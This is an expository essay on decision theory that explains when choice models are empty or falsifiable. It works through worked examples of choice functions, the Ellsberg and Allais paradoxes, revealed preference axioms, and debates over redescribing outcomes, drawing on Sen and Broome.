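# How the behaviour a choice model allows shows whether it is empty or falsifiable

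## What it means for a choice model to rule something out

A choice model is a rule, or a family of rules, for which option a person takes from those available. Economists use choice models to predict purchases, insurance decisions and bets, and decision theorists also use them to define ideas such as risk aversion or temptation exactly. Most of these models contain something that nobody can observe directly, usually a preference, which the modeller can choose to suit the person. If the modeller has enough freedom in that choice, the model can fit any behaviour at all, and one learns nothing about the person from a good fit. One can often determine exactly whether a model has this defect, because in many settings one can describe every possible pattern of behaviour and work out which patterns the model can produce.

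A menu is a set of options from which a person picks one. A choice function lists the pick from every menu. A data set is a finite list of observed choices, which may cover only some of the menus. The conceivable behaviours are all the patterns of choice that an observer could record in a given setting, before anyone applies a model. A model's consistent set contains those conceivable behaviours, perhaps all of them, that the model can produce for some setting of its unobserved parts.

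A model is empty if its consistent set contains every conceivable behaviour. It is falsifiable if some possible finite data set would contradict it. Its empirical content is what it rules out, meaning the conceivable behaviours outside the consistent set that observation could reveal.

### Three drinks and four menus

Suppose the options are tea, coffee and juice. A menu with one drink leaves nothing to choose, so only the three pairs and the full set matter. A person can choose either drink from each pair and any of the three from the full set. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions, which are the conceivable behaviours.

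In the simplest model of choice, the person has a fixed ranking of the drinks, with no ties, and always takes the highest-ranked drink on the menu. Three drinks allow six rankings, and each ranking produces a different choice function, so the consistent set has 6 members out of 24. Observing any of the other 18 would refute the model. In six of them, the choices from pairs run in a circle (tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea, or the reverse), which no ranking allows. In the remaining 12, the choices from pairs fit a ranking, but the person takes something other than its top drink from the full set.

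Suppose instead that the ranking may change from menu to menu. This second model can produce all 24 choice functions, and so fits every record, because for any recorded pick there is a ranking that puts that drink first. It also predicts nothing, since even after the person has chosen from all three pairs, it still allows any of the three drinks to be chosen from the full set. Under the fixed ranking, an observer who has seen those three choices can either name the drink the person will pick from the full set or, if the choices form a circle, already knows that the model has failed.

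### Content as prohibition

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known statement of the idea that a theory's content lies in what it excludes. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1962) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919. He had described a child's case to Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, and Adler analysed it easily without having seen the child. Popper illustrated the problem with one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives up his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory explains both men just as easily, the first by repression and the second by sublimation.

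Popper came to see this unbroken fit as a weakness, though followers of the two theories took it for a strength. He contrasted the theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and if they had found no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids some outcomes, and that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is."

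Popper judged Freud's and Adler's theories untestable because he could not think of any behaviour they could not explain. This falls short of a proof, since nobody had listed the conceivable behaviours and checked the theories against them. For a choice model such a list often exists, which makes it possible to prove that a model is empty. Popper also did not think that an untestable theory must be worthless or false. He expected that much of what Freud and Adler had seen might one day become part of a testable psychology. The same seems true of an empty choice model, which may be a sensible way to talk about decisions even though no record of choices can support it.

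*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) is a more technical source for the idea in economics. It examines what statisticians can infer about hidden causes from the variables they observe. A structure combines a probability distribution for the hidden variables with a relationship that ties them to the observed ones. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observed variables, and a model is a set of structures. Adding an assumption narrows the model. Koopmans and Reiersol call the assumption observationally restrictive if it rules out at least one distribution of observed variables that the wider model generates.

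The drinks show how an assumption can fail this test. The fixed ranking can be written as a utility number for each drink, with a higher number for a better drink. Requiring every number to lie between 0 and 1 restricts the numbers without restricting what anyone could observe, because numbers in that range can express any ranking, so all six choice functions remain. Requiring tea's number to exceed coffee's does restrict what anyone could observe, because it rules out three of the six.

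Koopmans and Reiersol's definition applies to one assumption relative to a wider model. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) restates it for a whole model, relative to a surrounding family of possible distributions. If that family includes every distribution and the model excludes none, no data can refute the model, so it is empty in the statistical sense.

A model can exclude something and still be untestable. Koopmans and Reiersol give the example of a hypothesis that a model's parameters take only rational values (fractions of whole numbers). The hypothesis excludes infinitely many values, but every excluded value has rational values arbitrarily close to it, and no sample is precise enough to tell them apart. A falsifiable model therefore has to exclude something that a finite amount of data could reveal. This problem doesn't arise with finitely many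 menus and exactly recorded choices, because the complete record is itself a finite data set.

### What a representation theorem adds

With three drinks, there are 24 choice functions, few enough to check by hand. With four, there are 20,736, of which 24 can come from a fixed ranking, and in many settings there are infinitely many conceivable behaviours. A representation theorem describes the behaviours consistent with a model without going through them one by one. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, describe such a theorem as a proof that a model of a given type predicts a person's choices if and only if those choices have certain properties, which decision theorists usually call axioms.

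When an observer sees only the pairs, a small theorem of this kind holds for the drinks. The choices fit a fixed ranking if and only if they do not form a circle. This condition is necessary because a ranking cannot produce a circle, so a circle refutes the model. It is also sufficient because every record without a circle fits some ranking, so the observer has nothing further to check.

If the observer also sees the choice from the full set, the absence of circles is still necessary for the choices to fit a ranking, but no longer sufficient. Of the 24 choice functions, 18 contain no circle, and only 6 of those fit a ranking. An observer who knew only to check for circles would accept 12 records that refute the model.

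Dekel and Lipman's main illustration is subjective expected utility, the standard economic model of choice under uncertainty. The person chooses among acts, where an act *f* yields an outcome *f*(*s*) in each state of the world *s*. In the model, the person has a probability *p*(*s*) for every state and a utility *u* for every outcome, and chooses the act with the largest sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all states. Nobody observes *p* or *u*. Some sceptics object that people rarely do such sums, but for Dekel and Lipman that objection concerns the story behind the model, while the model's predictions concern choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed what those predictions are by proving that a person whose choices satisfy a list of testable axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility with some probabilities and utilities, whatever goes on in the person's head.

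Seven years later, the economist Daniel Ellsberg used the list in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He asked what it could mean, in terms of refutable predictions, to say that someone does or does not act as if assigning probabilities to events. The axioms gave an answer for the person who does not. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two acts not depend on what they pay in states where both pay the same. Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person compares bet I with bet II, and then bet III with bet IV, on one ball drawn from the urn.

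| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do bets III and IV. If the yellow column is ignored, the second pair is identical to the first, so by the sure-thing principle a person who prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV. Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III.

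No assignment of probabilities fits this pattern. Let the utility of $100 be 1 and that of $0 be 0, and let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II requires *r* > *b*, but preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and hence *b* > *r*. The same contradiction follows from any utilities that rank $100 above $0. Leaving ties aside, subjective expected utility allows two of the four possible patterns of preference over the two comparisons.

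Whether the choice would refute the model doesn't depend on whether people really choose this way. Ellsberg's evidence that they do was informal. He asked colleagues and others hypothetical questions under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms or said they would. Others violated them and, after thinking it over, wanted to stand by their choices. Savage himself was in this second group when Ellsberg last asked him. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, surveys the experimental and theoretical literature that followed.

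Dekel and Lipman point out that without the axioms, no one could have known which general property of expected utility the urn calls into question. They report that Ellsberg himself was "considerably surprised" to find that it was the sure-thing principle.

Dekel and Lipman acknowledge that Ellsberg's argument uses only necessity, which is usually easier to prove than sufficiency. They argue that sufficiency is still worth proving because without it nobody knows whether the list of the model's implications is complete. Someone might know, for instance, that expected utility requires transitive and continuous preferences but not that it also requires the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. That person could look at the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that violates independence, and see no conflict with the model.

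A complete list also guards against reading too much into a model's story. Dekel and Lipman note that some axiomatisations of the minimax regret model do not require that people will find out later whether another action would have been better. The model's story, in which people dislike finding out that another action would have been better, naturally suggests that it applies only where they will find out.

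A representation theorem cannot change the set of choices that are consistent with a model. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, illustrate this with an imagined panel of consumers. If the choices of 78% of them are compatible with utility maximisation, then the choices of the same 78% satisfy the equivalent axioms, and the theory fits no better or worse against a rival than it did before. The theorem does make the theory's content easier to see. Not every axiom has to be falsifiable, because, as Chambers and Echenique (2016) observe in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, a theory can make some predictions that no data could falsify as well as those that make up its empirical content.

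### Empty relative to what can be observed

All the counts so far depend on which choices the observer sees. The fixed ranking excludes three quarters of the complete records for the drinks, but it excludes none when the records are short enough.

| Menus observed | Conceivable records | Records that fit a fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 2 |
| Two pairs | 4 | 4 |
| One pair and the full set | 6 | 4 |
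| All three pairs | 8 | 6 |
| All three pairs and the full set | 24 | 6 |

The model is empty for an observer who sees only two of the pairs, but one more menu makes it falsifiable. Similarly, in Ellsberg's urn example, subjective expected utility allows either preference between bets I and II, so an observer also needs the second comparison to test the model. A claim that a model is empty therefore always needs to specify the options, the menus and the kind of record.

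Choosing the setting is itself a theoretical decision. Gilboa and colleagues write that textbooks often treat a consumer's preference between any two bundles of goods as observable. Some economists think this assumes too much, because consumers actually choose only from what a budget allows. Others want to include more data, because people facing the same options twice may choose differently, and the frequencies of their choices can also be observed. Each view gives a different set of conceivable behaviours, and a model that is empty against one set may rule out much of another.

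Even the budget version generously assumes that economists could see what a household buys at any income and any prices. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a car priced at $10 with gasoline at $5,000 a gallon, which nobody expects to see. A model that excluded only purchases at prices like those would be falsifiable in principle but empty for anyone working with household surveys.

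## Choosing from menus with one fixed preference

The fixed ranking of the drinks is a small example of the standard economic model of choice, in which a person uses one strict ranking (one without ties) to choose from every menu. Such a ranking can generate a choice function if and only if the function satisfies a single condition.

### Two forms of the condition

The condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a person who picks an option from a menu to pick it again if some of the other options disappear. In symbols, if *c*(*A*) is the person's pick from menu *A*, then *c*(*A*) = *c*(*B*) whenever *A* lies inside a larger menu *B* and contains *c*(*B*). Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, finds early versions of the condition in John Nash's work on bargaining and Herman Chernoff's on statistical decisions.

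Someone who chooses tea from tea, coffee and juice, but coffee when only tea and coffee are available, violates the condition. If a waiter offers all three at once, this person will order tea. If the waiter asks about juice first, and offers tea and coffee only after the person declines it, the person will order coffee. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) make the general point in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that once the condition fails, one cannot describe the person's behaviour without knowing the order of the decisions.

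In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a similar condition for consumers' purchases, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Applied to menus, it requires that a person who takes *x* from a menu containing *y* never takes *y* from a menu containing *x*. If the person takes exactly one option from each menu, and the observer sees every menu, the two conditions are equivalent:

- Suppose the weak axiom fails, so that the person takes *x* from *A* and *y* from *B*, and both menus contain both options. The pair {*x*, *y*} lies inside *A* and inside *B*, so independence requires the person to take both *x* and *y* from it, which is impossible. Independence therefore fails too.
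- Suppose independence fails, so that the person takes *x* from *B* but takes *y* from a smaller menu *A* that still contains *x*. Both menus contain both options, so the weak axiom fails too.

### Why a strict ranking is the only explanation

The theorem is that a choice function on all menus satisfies independence if and only if one strict ranking generates it.

Choices generated by a ranking satisfy independence. If the person takes *x* from *B*, then *x* ranks above everything else in *B*, and so above everything else in any smaller menu drawn from *B* that contains *x*. The person therefore takes *x* from the smaller menu too, as independence requires.

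Proving the other direction requires constructing a ranking from the choices. The steps below follow Dean's proof in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, which covers a more general case that allows ties.

1. Say that *x* beats *y* if the person takes *x* from {*x*, *y*}. Every pair then has exactly one winner.
2. Suppose *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, and consider the menu {*x*, *y*, *z*}. The person cannot take *y* from it, because independence would then require *y* from {*x*, *y*}, where *x* wins. Nor can the person take *z*, because independence would require *z* from {*y*, *z*}, where *y* wins. So the person takes *x*, and independence requires *x* from {*x*, *z*}. Hence *x* beats *z*, and the pairwise results form a strict ranking with no circles.
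3. Take any menu *A*, and let *x* be the person's pick. For every other option *y* in *A*, the pair {*x*, *y*} lies inside *A*, so independence requires the person to take *x* from that pair. Hence *x* ranks above everything else in *A*, and the ranking generates the choice.

Any ranking that generates the choices has to agree with the picks from pairs, so only one ranking will do.

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) separates two roles of the weak axiom in theorems like this one. The axiom ensures that the choices reveal a ranking and that this ranking accounts for the choices. In the drinks example, no ranking can generate 18 of the choice functions. The six with a circle fail the first requirement, at step 2, and the other 12 fail the second, at step 3.

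The condition doesn't restrict what the person likes. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. These choices satisfy the condition, even though most people would find them irrational.

### How the consistent set shrinks

Each strict ranking generates a different choice function, so there are as many consistent choice functions as rankings. The number of possible choice functions grows far faster as options are added. With four options there are 20,736, because a choice function picks one option from each of the six pairs, the four trios and the full set (2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4). Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, calculate the share of choice functions that are consistent for three to six options.

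| Options | Conceivable choice functions | Generated by a strict ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | all |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | about 1 in 2.6 billion |
| 6 | about 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 720 | about 1 in 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

With two options the model is empty, because it allows either pick. As options are added, the share of possible behaviour it allows falls quickly, because the picks from pairs determine the picks from all larger menus. With four options, 24 of the 64 possible patterns of picks from pairs form a ranking, and each of those 24 allows only one of the 324 possible combinations of picks from the larger menus.

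Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements*, reach 864 by another route, which ignores the names of the options. Let *w* be the person's pick from all four options, *x* the pick from the remaining three, *y* the pick from the remaining two, and *z* the option left over. This labelling fixes three picks and leaves the picks from five pairs and three trios open, so there are 2⁵ × 3³ = 864 patterns. Only the pattern in which the person always takes the earliest letter available fits a ranking.

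A model's permissiveness is the share of conceivable behaviours it can produce. Low permissiveness makes a lucky fit improbable. For example, a person who chose at random from every menu that can be formed from four options would satisfy the condition once in 864 times. Giarlotta and colleagues also treat low permissiveness as a further reason to move to models of bounded rationality, which weaken the assumption of a single ranking. Low permissiveness alone doesn't justify that move, since a model that everybody obeyed could have the same share.

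### When some menus are missing

Real records rarely cover every menu. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) point out in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that ten options already give 1,013 menus of two or more. They count a partial record as consistent with a model only if the model can generate a complete choice function that agrees with the record on every observed menu.

Suppose the observer sees only the three pairs, and the person takes *x* from {*x*, *y*}, *y* from {*y*, *z*} and *z* from {*x*, *z*}. No ranking fits these choices, yet they satisfy independence, because no observed menu lies inside another, and the weak axiom, because no two options appear together more than once. De Clippel and Rozen show why checking only the observed menus is a mistake by considering what the person could take from all three options. Each option is rejected in one of its pairs, so any choice from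 all three would violate independence. The same holds if the person makes the opposite choice from each pair.

A person reveals a preference for *x* over *y* by taking *x* from any menu that also contains *y*. A strict ranking fits a partial record of choices if and only if these revealed preferences contain no circle of any length. If there is no circle, at least one option has no other option revealed preferred to it. We can rank that option first, remove it, and repeat with the rest until every option has a place.

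This test also explains why the model is empty for an observer who sees only two of the pairs. With {*x*, *y*} and {*x*, *z*}, the options *y* and *z* never meet, so no circle can form:

| Pick from {*x*, *y*} | Pick from {*x*, *z*} | A ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | *x* | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| *x* | *z* | *z*, *x*, *y* |
| *y* | *x* | *y*, *x*, *z* |
| *y* | *z* | *y*, *z*, *x* |

Observing choices from more menus does not always make the model falsifiable. With a fourth option *w*, all eight possible records of choices from {*w*, *x*}, {*x*, *y*} and {*y*, *z*} fit a ranking. Adding {*w*, *z*} completes a cycle and makes the model falsifiable, but 14 of the 16 possible records still fit.

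With larger menus, independence can allow records that the weak axiom excludes. Suppose one café offers tea, coffee and juice, and another offers tea, coffee and milk. Neither menu contains the other, so independence allows all nine records. The weak axiom excludes the two in which the person takes tea in one café and coffee in the other. Each of the other seven fits some ranking.

The weak axiom can be a sufficient test even when some menus are not observed. Border notes that the theorem needs only the pairs and trios, and Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, describe a similar requirement. But pairs are not always necessary. A lemma in *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that the weak axiom is enough if the observer sees every menu of one fixed size, which must be at least three. The observer may also see some larger menus. For example, with four options and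 only the four trios observed, 12 of the 81 possible records satisfy the axiom, and all 12 fit a ranking.

### Letting the preference depend on the menu

Missing data can make the model empty for a particular observer, but some changes to the model make it empty even for an observer who sees every menu. The second model of the drinks, for example, lets the ranking vary from menu to menu without restriction. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, note that every choice function then fits, however many options there are.

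The reason for the change is often sensible. Kalai and colleagues cite Luce and Raiffa's 1957 example of a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner might take the frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. These choices violate independence, though few people would call the diner confused.

To restore content, the model must connect the preferences on different menus. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, study such a rule, mainly for group decisions. If the person strictly prefers *x* to *y* on some menu, they must still do so when other options are removed, though ties need not persist. The person chooses whatever no other option on the menu beats, and the strict preferences on any one menu may not form a cycle.

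Brandt and Dong credit Tyson (2008) with showing that this model allows exactly the choices that satisfy an expansion condition. Under this condition, a person who takes *x* from each of two menus also takes *x* from the two menus combined. With three drinks, 12 of the 24 choice functions satisfy it. When the pairwise choices form a ranking, one drink wins both of its pairs, so the person must take it from the full set. This gives the six choice functions that a fixed ranking generates. When the pairwise choices form a circle, no drink wins both of its pairs, so the person may take any drink from the full set. This adds the six circular choice functions.

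The model can fit a cycle. Suppose a person chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, and chooses *x* from all three. On the full menu, let the person strictly prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, with *x* and *z* tied, so that only *x* is unbeaten. Removing *y* may turn the tie into a strict preference for *z*, because the rule preserves only strict preferences. If the model forbade ties on every menu, the ranking on the full menu would fix all the others, and only the original six choice functions would remain.

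If the diner dislikes frog's legs and would choose chicken over them, chicken is chosen over each alternative in a pair. The expansion condition then requires the diner to choose chicken from the full menu, but the diner chooses steak. The rule therefore gives the model content partly by excluding the most natural version of the story that made menu-dependent preference attractive. Other remedies include limiting the number of rankings, or treating steak from a good kitchen as a different option from steak elsewhere, though redefining options this way can also fit any choices if nothing limits it.

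### Allowing ties without observing them

Allowing ties is another small change that makes the model empty, even if the preference stays fixed. People are sometimes indifferent, so the model might require only that the person choose one of the best options on each menu. Dean points out that any data set fits this model, because one can give every option the same utility. Every option is then among the best on every menu, so any choice is allowed. Even the circular choices fit, and observing more menus cannot rule the model out.

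Forbidding ties brings back the strict ranking. Alternatively, the observer can record every option that the person would be happy to take from each menu. The model must then match that whole set, so a single refused option refutes constant utility.

For records of this kind, Dean splits the weak axiom into two conditions. First, an option that is acceptable on one menu must stay acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. Second, if two options are both acceptable on one menu, then after more options are added to that menu, either both are acceptable or neither is. If the observer sees every menu, a record satisfies both conditions if and only if a utility function generates it. With three drinks, there are three possible answers for each pair and seven for the full set, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 conceivable records. Only 13 satisfy both conditions, one for each ranking of the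 drinks with ties allowed.

The choice between these remedies depends partly on how common indifference is. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects choose several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most subjects came close to maximising a utility function, and most of those who did revealed at least one real indifference, typically more than three. Ruling out ties would make the model falsifiable again, but only by assuming something false about these subjects.

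When a person picks several options from a menu, the observer has to know what the picks mean. Alva and Doğan note that they may express indifference or form a shortlist from which the person will choose later. The observer may also miss some acceptable options. *Preference Identification* (2018) therefore distinguishes a preference that makes every observed pick optimal from one whose optimal options are exactly the observed picks. Only the second, stricter requirement is enough by itself to stop a constant utility from fitting all possible choices. With shopping data, economists usually rule out constant utility by assuming that people prefer more to less.

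Outside the laboratory, an observer may not know how many choices they have seen. Border describes going to the same cafeteria three days running and having a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. These could be three choices from one menu, which would suggest indifference among the three dishes. They could also be a single choice of a plan that assigns a dish to each day, and Border remarks that almost nothing useful follows from one such observation.

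## Redescribing the options until every choice fits

The diner's choices fit a fixed ranking if steak from a good kitchen counts as a different option from steak elsewhere. The same move works on any record of choices, because choices can conflict only if they have options in common, and no option appears twice if its description can include everything about the situation in which the person chooses it. Philosophers use the term "individuation of outcomes" for the question of when two outcomes count as the same.

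If the description of each of the three drinks includes the menu, tea from {tea, coffee} and tea from {tea, juice} are different options. There are then nine options, six from the three pairs and three from the full set, and each appears on only one menu. Whichever option the person takes from each menu, a ranking that puts those four above the other five generates the choices, so all 24 choice functions fit. The model is as empty as it was when the ranking could vary from menu to menu, even though the ranking is now fixed.

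Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, explicitly model how finely options are described. They write (*x*, *A*) for choosing *x* from menu *A*, and add a relation that specifies when (*x*, *A*) and (*x*, *B*) count as the same thing. The model is the ordinary one of a fixed preference if they always do, and empty if they never do. A relation between these extremes may rule out some behaviour, depending on which situations it groups together.

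### The guest who takes the second-largest piece

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a guest picks first from a plate of cake. The guest takes the small piece when the plate holds a small and a medium piece, but takes the medium piece when there is also a large one. The guest always takes the second-largest piece to be polite.

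These choices violate independence, which requires a guest who takes the medium piece from the three to still take it when the large piece is removed. The guest takes the small piece instead. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) considers two ways of removing the violation. One is to include in each option what the guest leaves for the other person. Taking the medium piece and leaving only the small one is then a different option from taking the medium piece and leaving the small and the large. The two menus now share no options, so independence doesn't restrict how the guest's choice from one relates to the choice from the other.

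The other description identifies each piece only by its place in the order of size. The guest now chooses from {second-largest, largest} and then from {smallest, second-largest, largest}, and takes the second-largest both times. Baccelli and Mongin write that independence holds vacuously under both descriptions, but this seems wrong for this one. The first menu is now a subset of the second, so independence restricts the guest's choices, and they satisfy it. The table shows which of the six possible records fit a fixed ranking under each description.

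| Taken from small and medium | Taken from all three | Described by size | Described by place | Described by size and what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Small | Medium (Sen's guest) | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Small | Large | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Medium | Small | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Medium | Medium | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Medium | Large | Fits | Fits | Fits |

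Describing the pieces by place rules out as many records as describing them by size, though different ones. A guest who takes the medium piece both times is consistent by size but inconsistent by place, because that piece was the largest on the plate the first time and the second-largest the next. So redescribing the options empties the model here only when the description is so fine that no option appears twice.

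Sen's guest fits both of the last two columns, and we cannot tell from the choices which description is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that redescription does not defeat Sen's argument, because we have to know what the guest is trying to do before we can judge the choices. They discuss a similar guest who won't take the only apple from a tray of pears but would take an apple if there were two. If the norm is never to take the last fruit of its kind, an apple from a tray with two apples is the same option as an apple from a tray with three. A guest who took an apple from the first tray and a pear from the second would then violate independence. They note that the norm could instead apply only to apples, or only to mangoes when older people are at the table. Each norm groups the trays differently and so rules out different choices.

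### Maurice's circular preferences

The philosopher John Broome used the example of a traveller, Maurice, to show that redescription also threatens transitivity, the requirement that preferences not run in a circle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs the argument from Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home would look cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. On this account, staying at home counts as two different options, depending on the alternative.

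| Offer | Maurice's choice | The choice with home split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Home, having declined Rome, over Rome |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Rome over mountaineering |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Mountaineering over home, having declined mountaineering |

The last column, read from top to bottom, ranks the four options without a circle. Splitting one option has made the model empty for these three offers, because the pairs now link the four options in a line and all eight patterns of choice fit some ranking, whereas only six did before.

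Transitivity still restricts Maurice's preferences among the four options, but no choice he makes could show that he violates it. Nobody can offer him a choice between the two ways of staying at home, because the description of each includes a different alternative. Broome distinguishes a preference between those two from practical preferences, which a person could act on. Mamou reports that Broome called this the emptiness problem, because someone who may always describe outcomes more finely can make any preferences transitive.

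### Adding regret to the Allais choices

Expected utility has more structure than a ranking, but redescribing the options can also reconcile it with choices that seem to violate it. In the paradox the French economist Allais published in 1953, a person chooses between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D. Baccelli and Mongin present the lotteries as bets on one ball drawn from an urn of 100, with prizes in millions of francs.

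| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A and D. A pays 100 for certain. In the second choice, both lotteries will probably pay nothing, so D's larger prize seems worth a slightly smaller chance of winning.

No utility function *u* over amounts of money allows this. Preferring A to B requires

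*u*(100) > 0.89*u*(100) + 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides leaves

0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0).

Preferring D to C requires the reverse of this last inequality. The person may therefore choose A with C or B with D, but not A with D or B with C.

Now suppose that someone who chooses B and draws ball 11 would regret giving up a certain 100, but that someone who chooses D and draws ball 11 would feel no such regret, since they would probably have won nothing either way. The first outcome becomes "0 with regret", with utility *u*(0) − *r*, while the second remains 0. Let *u*(0) = 0, *u*(100) = 1, *u*(500) = 1.12 and *r* = 0.5. Over balls 1 to 11, A contributes 0.11 to expected utility and B contributes 0.107, so the person takes A. Over the same balls, C contributes 0.11 and D contributes 0.112, so the person takes D. The sure-thing principle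 no longer connects the choices, because B and D now differ on ball 11 as well as on balls 12 to 100.

If *r* can be any number, the model allows all four patterns. If regret can only make an outcome worse, *r* cannot be negative, and the model is still falsifiable because it excludes choosing B with C. That pattern would require the person to enjoy having missed the certain prize.

Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under such a scheme "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that the theory becomes empty without constraints on how one interprets the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin quote both remarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) adds an unspecified term to the regretted outcome in the same way, and warns that a similar redescription could accommodate any violation of expected utility.

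Baccelli and Mongin also object that the redescription is incomplete. If missing a better prize causes regret, a person who chooses A should feel some on balls 1 to 10, where B would have paid 500. They work through the minimax regret rule, under which the person picks the lottery whose largest regret on any ball is smaller. A's largest regret is *u*(500) − *u*(100), on balls 1 to 10, and B's is *u*(100) − *u*(0), on ball 11. C and D have the same two largest regrets, so, ties aside, a person who chooses A must also choose C, and the rule excludes the choices that regret was supposed to explain. Other rules that compare the lotteries ball by ball have the same consequence, though one well-known regret theory can produce Allais's choices by assuming separate draws for the two lotteries.

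A theory based on disappointment does better because it compares a prize with what the same lottery would have paid on other balls. B pays 139 on average and D pays 50. Suppose a prize loses 0.5 in utility if it is more than 100 below its lottery's average. Only the zero in B falls that far short, so with the numbers used above, the theory again predicts A and D. The sure-thing principle now fails for amounts of money, since the value of a prize on one ball depends on the prizes on the others. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither theory can both explain Allais's choices and preserve the principle.

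The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. In this example, the two approaches allow the same choices. The model has empirical content because the modeller has specified when the 0.5 applies, whether it is part of the outcome's description or part of the rule for evaluating lotteries.

### Limiting what a description may include

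Broome's own remedy was a principle of individuation, under which two outcomes count as distinct only if they differ in a way that could rationally justify preferring one of them. Broome also proposed a variant that allows outcomes to be described in any detail, but requires a person to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. In Maurice's case, the effect of either proposal depends on whether one thinks that avoiding cowardice could rationally justify a preference.

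| Judgement about the two ways of staying at home | Patterns that fit, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing justifies preferring one to the other | 6 |
| It is rational to prefer either | 8 |
| Staying at home is worse after declining mountaineering | 7 |

The first judgement restores the original test, which Maurice fails. The third allows Maurice's circle but excludes the reverse one, in which a person chooses home over mountaineering, mountaineering over Rome and Rome over home. Broome's remedy can therefore restore content, but only by relying on a view about what is worth caring about, which the record of choices does not supply.

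Broome thought this consequence damaging for moderate followers of David Hume, who hold that any preference is rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. They cannot say that a preference between the two ways of staying at home is unjustified. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, concluded that the moderate must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences. Mamou replies that decision theory assumes a description that captures what matters to the person, so it cannot be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. Mamou thinks the moderate position survives but needs a separate theory of how people represent their options. That may answer Broome, but anyone who wants to test the model still has to find such a theory.

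Another proposal limits descriptions to what the person actually cares about. Baccelli and Mongin discuss two versions, which the philosopher Lara Buchak drew from work by James Dreier and Philip Pettit. In Dreier's version, outcomes are different if and only if the person prefers one to the other. In Pettit's, they are different if and only if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the two versions are distinct, since the properties a person wants are the reasons for their preferences. They prefer Dreier's version to Broome's principle because a reason that would justify a choice may not be the chooser's reason.

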